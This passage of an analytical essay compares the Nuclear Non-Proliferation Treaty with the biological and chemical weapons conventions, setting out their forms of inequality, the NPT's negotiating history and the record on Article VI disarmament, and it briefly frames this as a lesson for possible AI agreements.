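# Unequal and Equal Weapons Treaties: The NPT, the Chemical and Biological Bans, and Lessons for AI Agreements

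## Three treaties and what makes a treaty unequal

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) are the main international agreements against weapons of mass destruction. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, leaves five states with nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids them to every other party. This makes it a two-tier treaty, one that permits some parties what it forbids to others. The BWC (1972, in force 1975) and the CWC (1993, in force 1997) are total bans that bind the United States and Russia on the same terms as Fiji. A similar choice now arises over artificial intelligence, where some possible agreements would let a few states or companies hold capabilities that everyone else would have to forgo.

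### What each treaty forbids, and who checks

According to a declassified US government paper on the draft NPT, held by the National Security Archive, Articles I and II are the core of the treaty. Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Because the ban on help covers only non-nuclear-weapon states, one of the five may lawfully help another with its warheads. The United States and the United Kingdom have worked together on theirs under a bilateral agreement since 1958. Article II bars the non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons.

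No article grants the five a right to their arsenals. They may keep these weapons because the prohibition in Article II applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states, and Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out inspections and accounting, called safeguards, which are meant to show that nobody is diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. According to the encyclopedia entry *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, Treaty on the*, the NPT requires inspection of significant nuclear activities in all member countries except the five nuclear-weapon states.

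The NPT has 190 parties, or 191 if North Korea is counted, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. The larger figure is the 193 UN members minus India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan, plus the Holy See and Palestine. North Korea joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 and suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it had left the treaty. Article X requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that only one day of its 1993 notice remained. The other parties have never agreed on its status, as Hiroshima for Peace reports. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) counts 191 parties but also states that North Korea withdrew. In May 2026 North Korea's UN envoy repeated that the treaty does not bind his country, according to CP24's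 *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

Iran could lower the count again by leaving the NPT. Its parliament debated withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The Russian daily Kommersant, in *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* ("Iran's parliament is ready to leave the NPT 'in the shortest time'"), reported that exit bills were already registered in parliament and awaiting a decision by the country's leadership. Iran remains a party until three months after it gives notice of withdrawal.

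India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are nuclear-armed but are not among the recognised five. India and Pakistan both tested and declared their weapons in 1998. Israel has never confirmed having any, though nearly everyone believes it does. North Korea has conducted six tests since 2003. The nine states together had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

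The BWC is much shorter, at 15 articles, and its core is simpler. Each party promises never to make, obtain or keep biological agents or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the type and the quantity. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to develop a vaccine, but keeping a large amount without such a reason is a breach. Article I does not list "use" among the forbidden acts because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed use in war.

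Nobody inspects for compliance with the BWC. A party that suspects another of a violation has essentially two options: consult it under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. A working group has been trying to strengthen these provisions. By the count of the monitoring project CBW Events (2026), the group had spent 50 working days on substance in its four-year process and had ten left before a review conference due in 2027. It had drafted concrete text by the end of 2025 but deadlocked over procedure and could not formally adopt a substantive report, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

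Counts of BWC members differ by one. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 parties and four states that have signed without ratifying. SIPRI counts 190, including Comoros and Kiribati, which it says joined in 2025. The UN figure is safer because UNODA houses the convention's support unit, and *The Biological Weapons Convention*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also gives 189 as of December 2025.

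Unlike the BWC, the CWC has a standing inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention forbids parties to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires any party that has them to destroy them while inspectors watch. Every party must also declare relevant chemicals and facilities to the OPCW each year, even if it has never had chemical weapons, a rule restated in OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). In addition to routine visits, any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any other. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the principle as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal.

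The CWC had 193 parties in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Only four UN members are missing. Israel has signed but not ratified, and North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have done neither, as OPCW (2025) reported. (The Arms Control Association credits the NPT with the widest membership of any arms control agreement. On current counts that honour belongs to the CWC.)

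The table paraphrases the core articles of the three treaties side by side. The NPT text comes from UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the BWC text from Kenya's Ministry of Interior (2024), and the CWC text from the online law library PacLII.

| Article | Whom it binds | Content |
|---|---|---|
| NPT I | The five nuclear-weapon states | No transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, to anyone; no help to non-nuclear-weapon states in making or acquiring them |
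| NPT II | All other parties | No receiving, making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons; no seeking or receiving help in making them |
| NPT III | Non-nuclear-weapon states; every party when it exports | Non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities; exporters supply them with such material and specialised equipment only under safeguards |
| NPT VI | Every party | Pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament |
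| NPT IX(3) | (definition) | A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 |
| BWC I | Every party | Never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification, or the means to deliver them for hostile purposes |
| BWC II | Every party | Destroy existing stocks, or divert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of entry into force |
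| CWC I | Every party | Never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to; destroy existing weapons and production plants |
| CWC IV | Every party with chemical weapons | Destroy them under inspection, starting within two years of joining and finishing within ten years of the convention's entry into force |

### Four kinds of inequality

Calling the NPT "unequal" is correct but imprecise. A treaty can treat its parties differently in what it forbids, who is subject to inspection, who gets access to civil technology, and who has power over decisions. All three treaties are equal in some of these respects and unequal in others.

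As the table shows, the NPT prohibits different things for the five nuclear-weapon states than for everyone else, while the BWC and the CWC each apply the same prohibitions to all parties. (A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons for all its parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.) The biological ban is the same for every party, but it depends on the purpose for which material is held, so a state with a large biodefence programme can lawfully hold more dangerous material than a state with none.

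The NPT's inspection rules, like its prohibition, favor the nuclear-weapon states. Japan must open all its civil nuclear material to IAEA inspection, while the United States need not open any, though all five nuclear-weapon states have voluntarily accepted inspections at some civil sites. The difference is defensible because safeguards exist to catch diversion to weapons, and a state that may lawfully make weapons has little reason to divert material in secret. But a reactor operator in a non-nuclear-weapon state still bears costs and intrusions that an American competitor can avoid.

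The BWC treats all parties equally on inspections, but only because it has none. The CWC applies the same rules to every party, but the inspection burden is heaviest on states with large chemical industries and, above all, on possessor states, the parties that declared chemical weapons and had to destroy them by a deadline. Russia and the United States declared the largest stockpiles. The CWC therefore sends inspectors first to the most heavily armed states, whereas the NPT does not require them to accept inspections. A challenge inspection is also hard to block for political reasons, because the OPCW's Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours, and only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

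All three treaties offer every party access to civil technology, but some parties face more restrictions than others. Article IV of the NPT affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and Article X of the BWC and Article XI of the CWC contain comparable promises about biology and chemistry. Under NPT Article III, however, a non-nuclear-weapon state can import nuclear material only under safeguards, a condition the treaty does not attach to sales to the five nuclear-weapon states. For biology and chemistry, much of the restriction comes from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement outside the treaties through which exporting states coordinate their controls. A party to both conventions can therefore comply fully and still be refused exports. The CWC also restricts trade in the most sensitive chemicals with states that have not joined, an inequality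 those states can end by joining.

The total bans look least equal in how they distribute power over decisions. The BWC's ordinary business is fairly democratic. Annual meetings of the parties manage its budget, organisation and programme of work (UNIDIR, 2026). Amendments need acceptance by a majority, and no state has a special vote. But complaints about violations go to the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, each have a veto. So although the BWC forbids germ weapons to Russia and Kenya on identical terms, only Russia can veto a Security Council investigation of itself.

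The parties to the CWC make their main decisions within the OPCW. Its 41-member Executive Council has no permanent members and no vetoes, and the parties were due to elect 21 members on 24 November 2026 for two-year terms. Seats are allocated by region, and some of each region's seats go to the states with the most significant chemical industries. This mildly favors states with large industries, though which states benefit can change as industries grow. But a single negative vote from any party, however small, defeats an amendment to the treaty.

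Under Article VIII of the NPT, each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment, a privilege they have in neither of the other two treaties. An amendment needs approval from a majority of the parties, including all five and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Other Board members can therefore block one too, but most Board seats rotate, while the five keep their veto permanently. Non-nuclear-weapon states cannot vote away the two-tier structure, however large their majority. The NPT's review conferences, where parties periodically assess the treaty, run by consensus, so every party has the same power to block agreement. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and May 2026 all ended without an agreed document.

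### Recorded or created, temporary or permanent

One defense of the NPT is that it recorded an existing inequality rather than creating one. The five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes had all tested weapons before anyone signed, and they would have kept their arsenals if the negotiations had collapsed.

That correctly describes who had the weapons, but it is wrong about rights. Before 1968, no worldwide treaty prevented Sweden or Switzerland from building a nuclear weapon, which both had looked into, so formally they had the same freedom as France. Article II of the NPT took that freedom away from states that joined as non-nuclear-weapon states, while Article I did not take it from the five nuclear-weapon states. The treaty also introduced the unequal inspections.

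A state's legal class under the NPT does not change when it gains or gives up nuclear weapons, because Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India, Pakistan and Israel have had nuclear weapons for decades, but they can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving the weapons up. Britain would remain a nuclear-weapon state even if it dismantled its last warhead.

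States also started out unequal under the CWC, because a handful had chemical weapons and most had none. The convention required parties to declare what they had within 30 days of its entry into force for them, and gave possessors until 2007 to destroy their weapons, with provision for extensions. Possessors therefore had extra duties for a while, but only until they had given up their weapons and were in the same position as everyone else. The BWC allowed nine months for states to give up their biological weapons.

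The NPT has no such date. Its inequality is meant to be temporary, since Article VI commits all parties to negotiate towards disarmament, but the five keep their status even if the negotiations fail or never start. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, after which the parties had to decide whether to renew it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Since then Article VI has been the only operative clause that marks the five's exemption as provisional.

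## How the NPT came to recognise five nuclear-weapon states

### How the cut-off date works

The cut-off date in Article IX(3), 1 January 1967, first appeared in the American and Soviet drafts of August 1967. It had already passed by then, so no state could rush to test a weapon before it.

Shaker (1980), who served on Egypt's delegation to the talks, recounts in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* how the case for a fixed date emerged from an argument over earlier drafts. The American draft of August 1965 left a blank for the date in its definition of a nuclear power. The first Soviet draft, in September 1965, referred only to parties "possessing" nuclear weapons and gave no date. The British delegate objected that a state could then delay ratifying, build a bomb, and join with the privileges of a nuclear power. A country that only looked after an ally's warheads might also have qualified.

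Under the final rule, a country cannot gain recognition by testing a device in 1967 or later, as a US official, Adrian Fisher, confirmed to the Senate. A non-nuclear-weapon party that tests breaks Article II, and a country outside the treaty that tests could gain the status only through an amendment, which any of the five can veto. Shaker found one theoretical gap, which is that a country that had secretly exploded a device before 1967 could reveal it later and claim the status, but none has done so.

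China qualified because it had tested a nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964, about two years before the treaty's cut-off date. It took no part in the negotiations and did not join until 1992, but the treaty allowed it to join as a nuclear-weapon state. France, which did not take up its seat at the talks, also joined in 1992. If the drafters had chosen the end of 1961 as the cut-off, China could have joined only by disarming, and it would almost certainly have stayed out.

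Israel narrowly missed the date, secretly building a bomb in 1967, according to the magazine Asterisk. An earlier bomb would not have qualified it either, because it had not exploded one. India exploded a device on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful, but this made no difference under the treaty. The definition of a nuclear-weapon state and the prohibition in Article II both cover any nuclear explosive device, whether or not it is meant as a weapon. India had never joined the NPT, so it broke no obligation under the treaty, but it did not gain nuclear-weapon-state status either.

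South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, the only status the treaty had ever allowed it.

The rule is easy to apply but crude. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's negotiator, divided the world into four groups: the superpowers, other states with some nuclear weapons, states able to build them, and states that plainly could not. She doubted that one treaty could fit them all. The final text put Sweden, which could have built a bomb, in the same class as countries with no reactors.

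### From the Irish proposals to Resolution 2028

The idea of separate duties for nuclear and non-nuclear states predates any superpower draft. In 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, proposed at the UN that nuclear powers should promise not to supply the weapons and that other states should refrain from making them. He thought the danger grew geometrically with each new nuclear state, because small countries had less to lose from a nuclear war and more to gain from a sudden advantage. He wanted the promise not to supply weapons because a state that feared its rival might receive a bomb would try to build its own.

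Aiken expected the complaint about inequality and got it at once. France, then about sixteen months from its first test, refused to be shut out while others enlarged their stockpiles. Argentina, which was not seeking a bomb, objected to "giving legal sanction to the unequal situation". Aiken answered that a state which gives up the bomb so that others will do the same serves its own vital interests. On this view, the state benefits mainly from its neighbours giving up the bomb too, and much less from the nuclear powers. This is a good explanation of why a country would sign, but it does less to explain why the nuclear powers should owe nothing.

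The United States was slow to agree. It abstained on Ireland's 1960 text, which would have restricted passing nuclear information to allies just as Washington was proposing a shared missile force for NATO. Its delegate also complained that the text ignored the nuclear powers' responsibility to stop their build-up. Shaker finds it ironic that India and others later used the same argument against the United States, when it wanted a treaty without any such obligation.

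On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted the Irish resolution. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not give up "control" of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them, and other states would not make them or acquire control of them. The United States could vote in favour because the word "control" allowed American warheads to remain in Germany as long as Americans held them. The resolution did not limit how many weapons the nuclear powers built. Shaker warns against reading the vote as approval of their build-up, because the idea behind the agreement assumed that these powers would soon disarm. That may be right, but the operative text does not include this assumption.

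By 1965 there were two rival draft treaties, and the non-aligned states wanted to agree on principles before negotiating the wording. The United States thought this was unnecessary because the Irish resolution already supplied the principles. Ismail Fahmy of Egypt listed eleven points, including that a treaty should not give the nuclear powers privileges at the expense of everyone else. He then turned the list into a draft for the eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. These members were Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden.

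The UN General Assembly adopted their text on 19 November 1965 as Resolution 2028. It set five principles:

- no loopholes that would let anyone spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly;
- "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers;
- a step towards general disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular;
- workable provisions to make the treaty effective;
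- freedom for regions to ban nuclear weapons from their territory.

The resolution passed by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. Guinea abstained partly because it thought the nuclear powers meant to legalise their monopoly. Both superpowers had endorsed the wording in advance, which was easier because it didn't specify who had to find the balance "acceptable". Still, the resolution gave the other states a standard for judging the drafts over the next three years.

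### What the superpowers wanted

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear states. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told President Kennedy that eight more countries might have the bomb within ten years. His list included Sweden, India, Japan, Germany and Israel, according to Asterisk. The Soviet Union worried that an ally with a bomb might drag it into war. It had agreed in 1957 to help China with nuclear technology, but cancelled the deal in 1959 after a crisis over Taiwan's offshore islands showed that risk.

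By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. Its 1965 draft would have barred non-nuclear states from any share in the ownership, control, emplacement or use of nuclear weapons, including through alliances. This would have ruled out NATO's existing arrangements, which the American draft protected. The dispute delayed the treaty much more than the complaints of the non-aligned states did, and the two governments did not submit identical texts until 24 August 1967. Washington dropped its plan for a jointly owned NATO force. In turn, Moscow did not contest the American reading that the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not delivery vehicles, so American weapons could stay on allied soil under American control.

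Critics from the non-nuclear side see this as two rivals protecting their shared position, even at their own allies' expense. *Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, sets out that view and quotes Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, describing the treaty as "heavily weighted towards NWS interests" (NWS are nuclear-weapon states). The order of events partly supports the critics, because the superpowers first settled what mattered to them and the other states bargained mostly over what remained.

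### What the other states asked for and got

The non-nuclear states wanted different things. India and Sweden pressed for limits on the existing arsenals, and India also wanted protection against China. Brazil wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for engineering works. Mexico was building a Latin American zone free of nuclear weapons and worked mainly on turning vague intentions into treaty articles. Italy and West Germany already had American protection and were more concerned about their civil nuclear industries and about permanently giving up the option of nuclear weapons. West Germany belonged to neither the UN nor the Geneva committee, so it had to press its case through its allies.

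Civil technology was the easiest thing to concede. Article IV affirms the right to peaceful nuclear energy. A paragraph that owes much to Mexico also commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. States able to help must cooperate in developing civil uses, especially in non-nuclear countries. However, the article sets no amounts or prices and does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, which can produce material for both reactors and bombs. Miller and colleagues describe a lasting dispute over the article, which many non-nuclear states consider a core benefit of joining and many Western specialists consider a design flaw.

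Brazil and India failed to win the right to conduct their own peaceful nuclear explosions. From August 1966 the United States argued that any country that learned to set off a nuclear charge to dig a canal would also learn to set off a bomb, and most delegations accepted this. Under Article V, nuclear-weapon states would instead supply the explosions at a price that excluded research costs, but they never supplied any.

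India, Sweden and the other non-aligned states wanted the treaty to name specific disarmament steps, such as an end to all nuclear tests and to the production of material for bombs. The superpowers' 1967 drafts offered only a statement of intent in the preamble. Mexico's proposal for an article led to Article VI, which creates a duty to negotiate but names no particular measure and sets no deadline for disarmament. The treaty mentions a test ban only in its preamble, which recalls a 1963 promise to keep seeking one. What Article VI requires has been in dispute ever since.

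Article VII required the fewest concessions from the superpowers. It preserves the right of any group of states to ban nuclear weapons from their own territories. This was the fifth principle of Resolution 2028, which Mexico had suggested. Latin American governments had already concluded a treaty with such a ban in February 1967.

Because nobody could enforce the promises, the non-nuclear states looked for ways to raise them again. Article VIII provided for a conference after five years to review whether the parties were realising the preamble's purposes and the treaty's provisions. A majority of the parties could call further conferences at five-year intervals. This gave critics a regular hearing and a text to cite, but no power to make the five nuclear-weapon states act.

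The 25-year term in Article X had more force. Italy had suggested in 1965 that states might renounce nuclear weapons by unilateral declaration for a limited time and see what the nuclear powers did meanwhile. The August 1967 drafts instead made the treaty permanent. After Italy and West Germany objected, the January 1968 draft set a 25-year term, after which a majority of the parties would choose between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for a further fixed period or periods. Any party could also leave earlier if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests.

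The treaty contains no security guarantee. In 1966 the Soviet Union had offered to include a promise not to use nuclear weapons against parties that had none on their territory, and Egypt and Romania proposed their own clauses. Nigeria wanted a promise of help for a state under nuclear attack. The nuclear powers in the negotiations replied that the matter was too complicated for the treaty and dealt with it in a separate Security Council resolution.

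The General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty on 12 June 1968. In the roll call that the IAEA reprinted, four states voted against (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) and 21 abstained. The eight states that had co-sponsored the principle of an acceptable balance disagreed on whether the treaty met it. Brazil, Burma and India abstained, and the other five voted in favour.

### Why inspections bind only one class

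Article III caused so much trouble that the August 1967 drafts left it blank. The final article requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, partly because its "exclusive purpose" is to verify that a state is keeping its obligations under the treaty. The five nuclear-weapon states mainly promise not to hand weapons over, and counting fuel at a power station would reveal little about whether they had done so.

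This logic explains why the five need not accept inspection, but it did not reassure the states that had to. West German industry feared that inspectors would take commercial secrets while American and Soviet competitors went uninspected. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, already inspected its members' plants, and they did not want a second set of inspectors. The drafters partly accommodated these concerns in Article III, which lets states conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA jointly, so Euratom's members could negotiate as a group, and requires that inspections avoid hampering economic development.

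President Johnson made the other concession outside the treaty text in December 1967, when he offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those of direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer. France, the Soviet Union and China followed with narrower ones, and the last of the five agreements took effect in 1989. Under a typical agreement, the government lists eligible civil facilities but no weapons plants, the IAEA picks a few to inspect, and the government may withdraw a facility or material from the arrangement.

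These offers spread some of the commercial burden and give inspectors practice at advanced plants. Inspectors still cannot confirm that a nuclear-weapon state has stopped making bombs, because it can make them at uninspected sites. Only an agreement to stop producing material for weapons would give inspectors a comparable commitment to verify, and Article III contains no such agreement.

### The extension of 1995

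The parties extended the treaty indefinitely at a conference in New York on 11 May 1995, without a vote because a majority plainly supported extension. The decision was part of a package that also strengthened the review process and set out principles and objectives. These included a complete test ban by 1996, early talks on ending production of material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals. South Africa, a party for less than four years, had proposed much of this. A separate resolution, meant to win the Arab states' support, called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

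Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force. There is still no treaty on bomb material and no weapons-free zone in the Middle East. Critics therefore argue that the non-nuclear states gave up their best leverage for too little in return. Until 1995, the five needed a majority of the parties to extend the NPT on a known date, and that majority could have granted ten years and asked to see results. Afterwards, a dissatisfied state could refuse consensus at a review conference or leave the treaty, but neither step compels the five to disarm.

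It is harder to say how much leverage was lost. The distant deadline had done little to restrain the superpowers, which still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended, according to Asterisk. Letting the treaty lapse would also have been a poor threat, because it would have released Iran and Iraq from their promises as well as Egypt. Aiken's 1958 point therefore worked against the states that wanted to bargain. Renewal for successive fixed periods, which Indonesia and some other non-aligned states preferred, would have been more useful to them. The five would have had to come back for votes, and the other states could have bargained without wanting the treaty to end. The promises of 1995 suggest that states could win concessions through such a vote, at least on paper, but the parties gave up the chance to hold another.

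## The promise to disarm in Article VI and its record

After 1995, the non-nuclear-weapon states had one sentence of treaty law, Article VI, with which to press the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. It obliges parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on the arms race, nuclear disarmament, and general and complete disarmament. Governments and lawyers have argued over almost every phrase of it.

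### What Article VI requires

The duty falls on "each of the Parties", so it binds Fiji as well as the United States. Only states with warheads can negotiate them away, but the wording lets each of the five nuclear-weapon states point to the others' obligations. At the 2026 review conference, the American delegate stressed that all five had Article VI responsibilities, to press China to join talks. China's delegate replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

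The verb "pursue" describes an effort, not an outcome, and "in good faith" sets a standard for that effort. In a 1969 case about North Sea seabed boundaries, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that states under a duty to negotiate must make the talks meaningful. A state does not do this if it insists on its own position and will not consider any change.

Article VI's only reference to time, "at an early date", appears in the phrase about the arms race, not the one about nuclear disarmament. General and complete disarmament would cover conventional forces too, and some nuclear-weapon states have suggested that nuclear disarmament must wait for it. The wording gives this view little support, because the article lists nuclear disarmament and general and complete disarmament as separate subjects.

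On the narrow reading, a state complies if it sincerely tries to negotiate, even if no agreement results. Christopher Ford, who worked on non-proliferation in the State Department under George W. Bush and Donald Trump, has defended this view, and successive US governments have held some version of it. The drafting history supports this reading, since the superpowers kept every specific disarmament step out of the article. It is hard to argue that governments unwilling to promise even a test ban had promised abolition. The American delegation went further in its closing statement in 2026: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, quotes the line in *The Bomb Wins Again* and objects that it turns the treaty upside down.

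The broad reading of Article VI comes from the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the judges split evenly on the hardest part of the question. But they all agreed that states must pursue "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. The court described this as a duty to achieve a precise result by a particular course of conduct.

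Critics of the opinion point out that it is not binding, that the Assembly had not asked about Article VI, and that no state can conclude a negotiation alone. The last objection is the best, but it doesn't excuse the states collectively if they never try to negotiate. On the text alone, the narrow reading seems stronger. But the choice between the two readings matters less than the amount of argument suggests, because even the narrow one requires states to negotiate. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found no talks under way between any nuclear-armed states to limit or reduce their arsenals.

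The five nuclear-weapon states could answer that they have made offers. Washington has proposed "strategic stability" talks among all five, Moscow has proposed keeping to expired limits for another year, and Beijing has proposed a treaty against using nuclear weapons first. Each has proposed the talks that would require it to give up the least, but a court would still struggle to find bad faith on that evidence. The narrow reading of Article VI is therefore a weak rule, since almost any government can claim to satisfy it.

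### The Marshall Islands cases

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, filed claims at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because those three had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction and the other six declined to appear. India and Pakistan are outside the NPT, so the claims against them relied on the argument that customary law imposes the same duty on all states.

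On 5 October 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed the Marshall Islands' cases against Britain, India and Pakistan without considering whether any of the three had breached its obligations. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the islands' earlier public statements had not made clear to each respondent that it was being accused of a breach. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. They voted nine to seven to dismiss the Indian and Pakistani cases.

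Another claimant could have avoided that defect by first sending a letter of complaint. Britain blocked this option in February 2017 by excluding claims about nuclear disarmament from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consented. A separate suit in the United States failed because the courts there held that they could not enforce Article VI. No court has therefore ruled on whether any of the five states is in breach, and there is now no obvious way for one to do so.

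### Whether the treaty is a bargain

People who accuse the five nuclear-weapon states of breaking their promise usually describe the treaty as a bargain. Alexis Cudey sets out the usual version in BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026), in which most states renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in exchange for a right to civil nuclear technology and a binding promise of disarmament talks.

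Ford rejects this picture in *Assessing the NPT Debates So Far*, an essay on his website, New Paradigms Forum. He argues that the treaty's founders saw non-proliferation as the overriding goal, and one that served the non-nuclear-weapon states perhaps most of all. He adds that the "three pillars" (non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use) began as a slogan that American diplomats used in the 1980s to try to get delegations to discuss something other than disarmament.

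Ford may well be right about the slogan, but the idea of an exchange is older and appears from Resolution 2028 through to the 1995 package. His account works better as an explanation of motives because, as Aiken argued in 1958, a state gains most from its neighbours' restraint, whatever happens to American warheads.

So "bargain" fairly describes the terms on which diplomats negotiated and extended the treaty, but it does not explain well why most members keep to it. The word can also mislead about the law, because nothing in Article II suspends a state's promise if the five nuclear-weapon states neglect Article VI. An aggrieved party would have to argue that a serious breach by others had released it, or give notice and withdraw.

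### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

Article VI names no specific measures, so the parties have tried to agree on some at review conferences. The resulting documents are political commitments, not amendments, although many governments regard them as agreed interpretations of the treaty. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as one of thirteen practical steps. In 2010 the conference adopted a 64-point action plan, in which the first 22 points concern disarmament.

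| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1995: conclude a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 | Negotiators met the deadline, but the treaty is not in force, because nine states whose ratification it needs, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified or (in Russia's case) have withdrawn ratification |
| 1995: start and finish early talks on a ban on producing bomb material | A few states have blocked the negotiations for three decades |
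| 2000: bring the START II treaty into force and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | START II never took effect; the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 |
| 2000: "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals | All five still have arsenals and are modernising them |
| 2010: hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The organisers never convened it; a separate UN process has met since 2019, without Israel |
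| 2010: bring New START into force and carry it out | The United States and Russia did so in 2011 and met its limits by 2018; it expired in 2026 |
| 2010: cut all types of nuclear weapon and reduce their role in military doctrine | Total numbers fell, but usable stockpiles have since grown, and several of the five now rely more on the weapons |

The five have largely observed the test ban, but they failed to bring the treaty into force. None has carried out a confirmed nuclear explosion since 1996, though the United States accuses China of a small test in 2020, which China denies. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2015) cited a monitoring report which found that the action plan was generally unimplemented after five years. New START was the clearest success, but the United States and Russia had signed it before they promised the conference that they would carry it out.

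### Fewer warheads, more of them usable

The strongest evidence in favour of the five nuclear-weapon states is the number of weapons they have scrapped. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 warheads at the 1986 peak. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives a total of 12,187 for January 2026, a fall of more than four-fifths. The United States and Russia made nearly all the cuts, partly under treaties with each other and partly by unilaterally scrapping weapons they no longer wanted after the Cold War.

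That total includes retired warheads waiting for dismantlement, so it can keep falling while usable forces grow. This has been going on for several years. By SIPRI's estimates, military stockpiles, meaning warheads available for use, rose from about 9,576 in January 2023 to 9,614 in January 2025 and 9,745 in January 2026. Over the last of those years the overall total fell by 54. Warheads deployed on missiles and aircraft rose by 100, to 4,012. (These are estimates that SIPRI revises as information improves, so a change of a hundred in one year is weak evidence by itself. The direction over several years is better evidence.)

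China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and has around 620 warheads. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia stockpiles now. France ordered an increase in March 2026 and said it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal, and Britain has raised its ceiling on warheads. The American and Russian stockpiles stayed roughly level in 2025, but SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads. It also expects the world total to start rising, because dismantlement is slowing.

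American officials have long cited cuts in nuclear weapons as proof of compliance, and the cuts are real. But Article VI also covers ending the arms race, the only goal its drafters treated as urgent, and the trend there is now in the wrong direction.

### The expiry of New START

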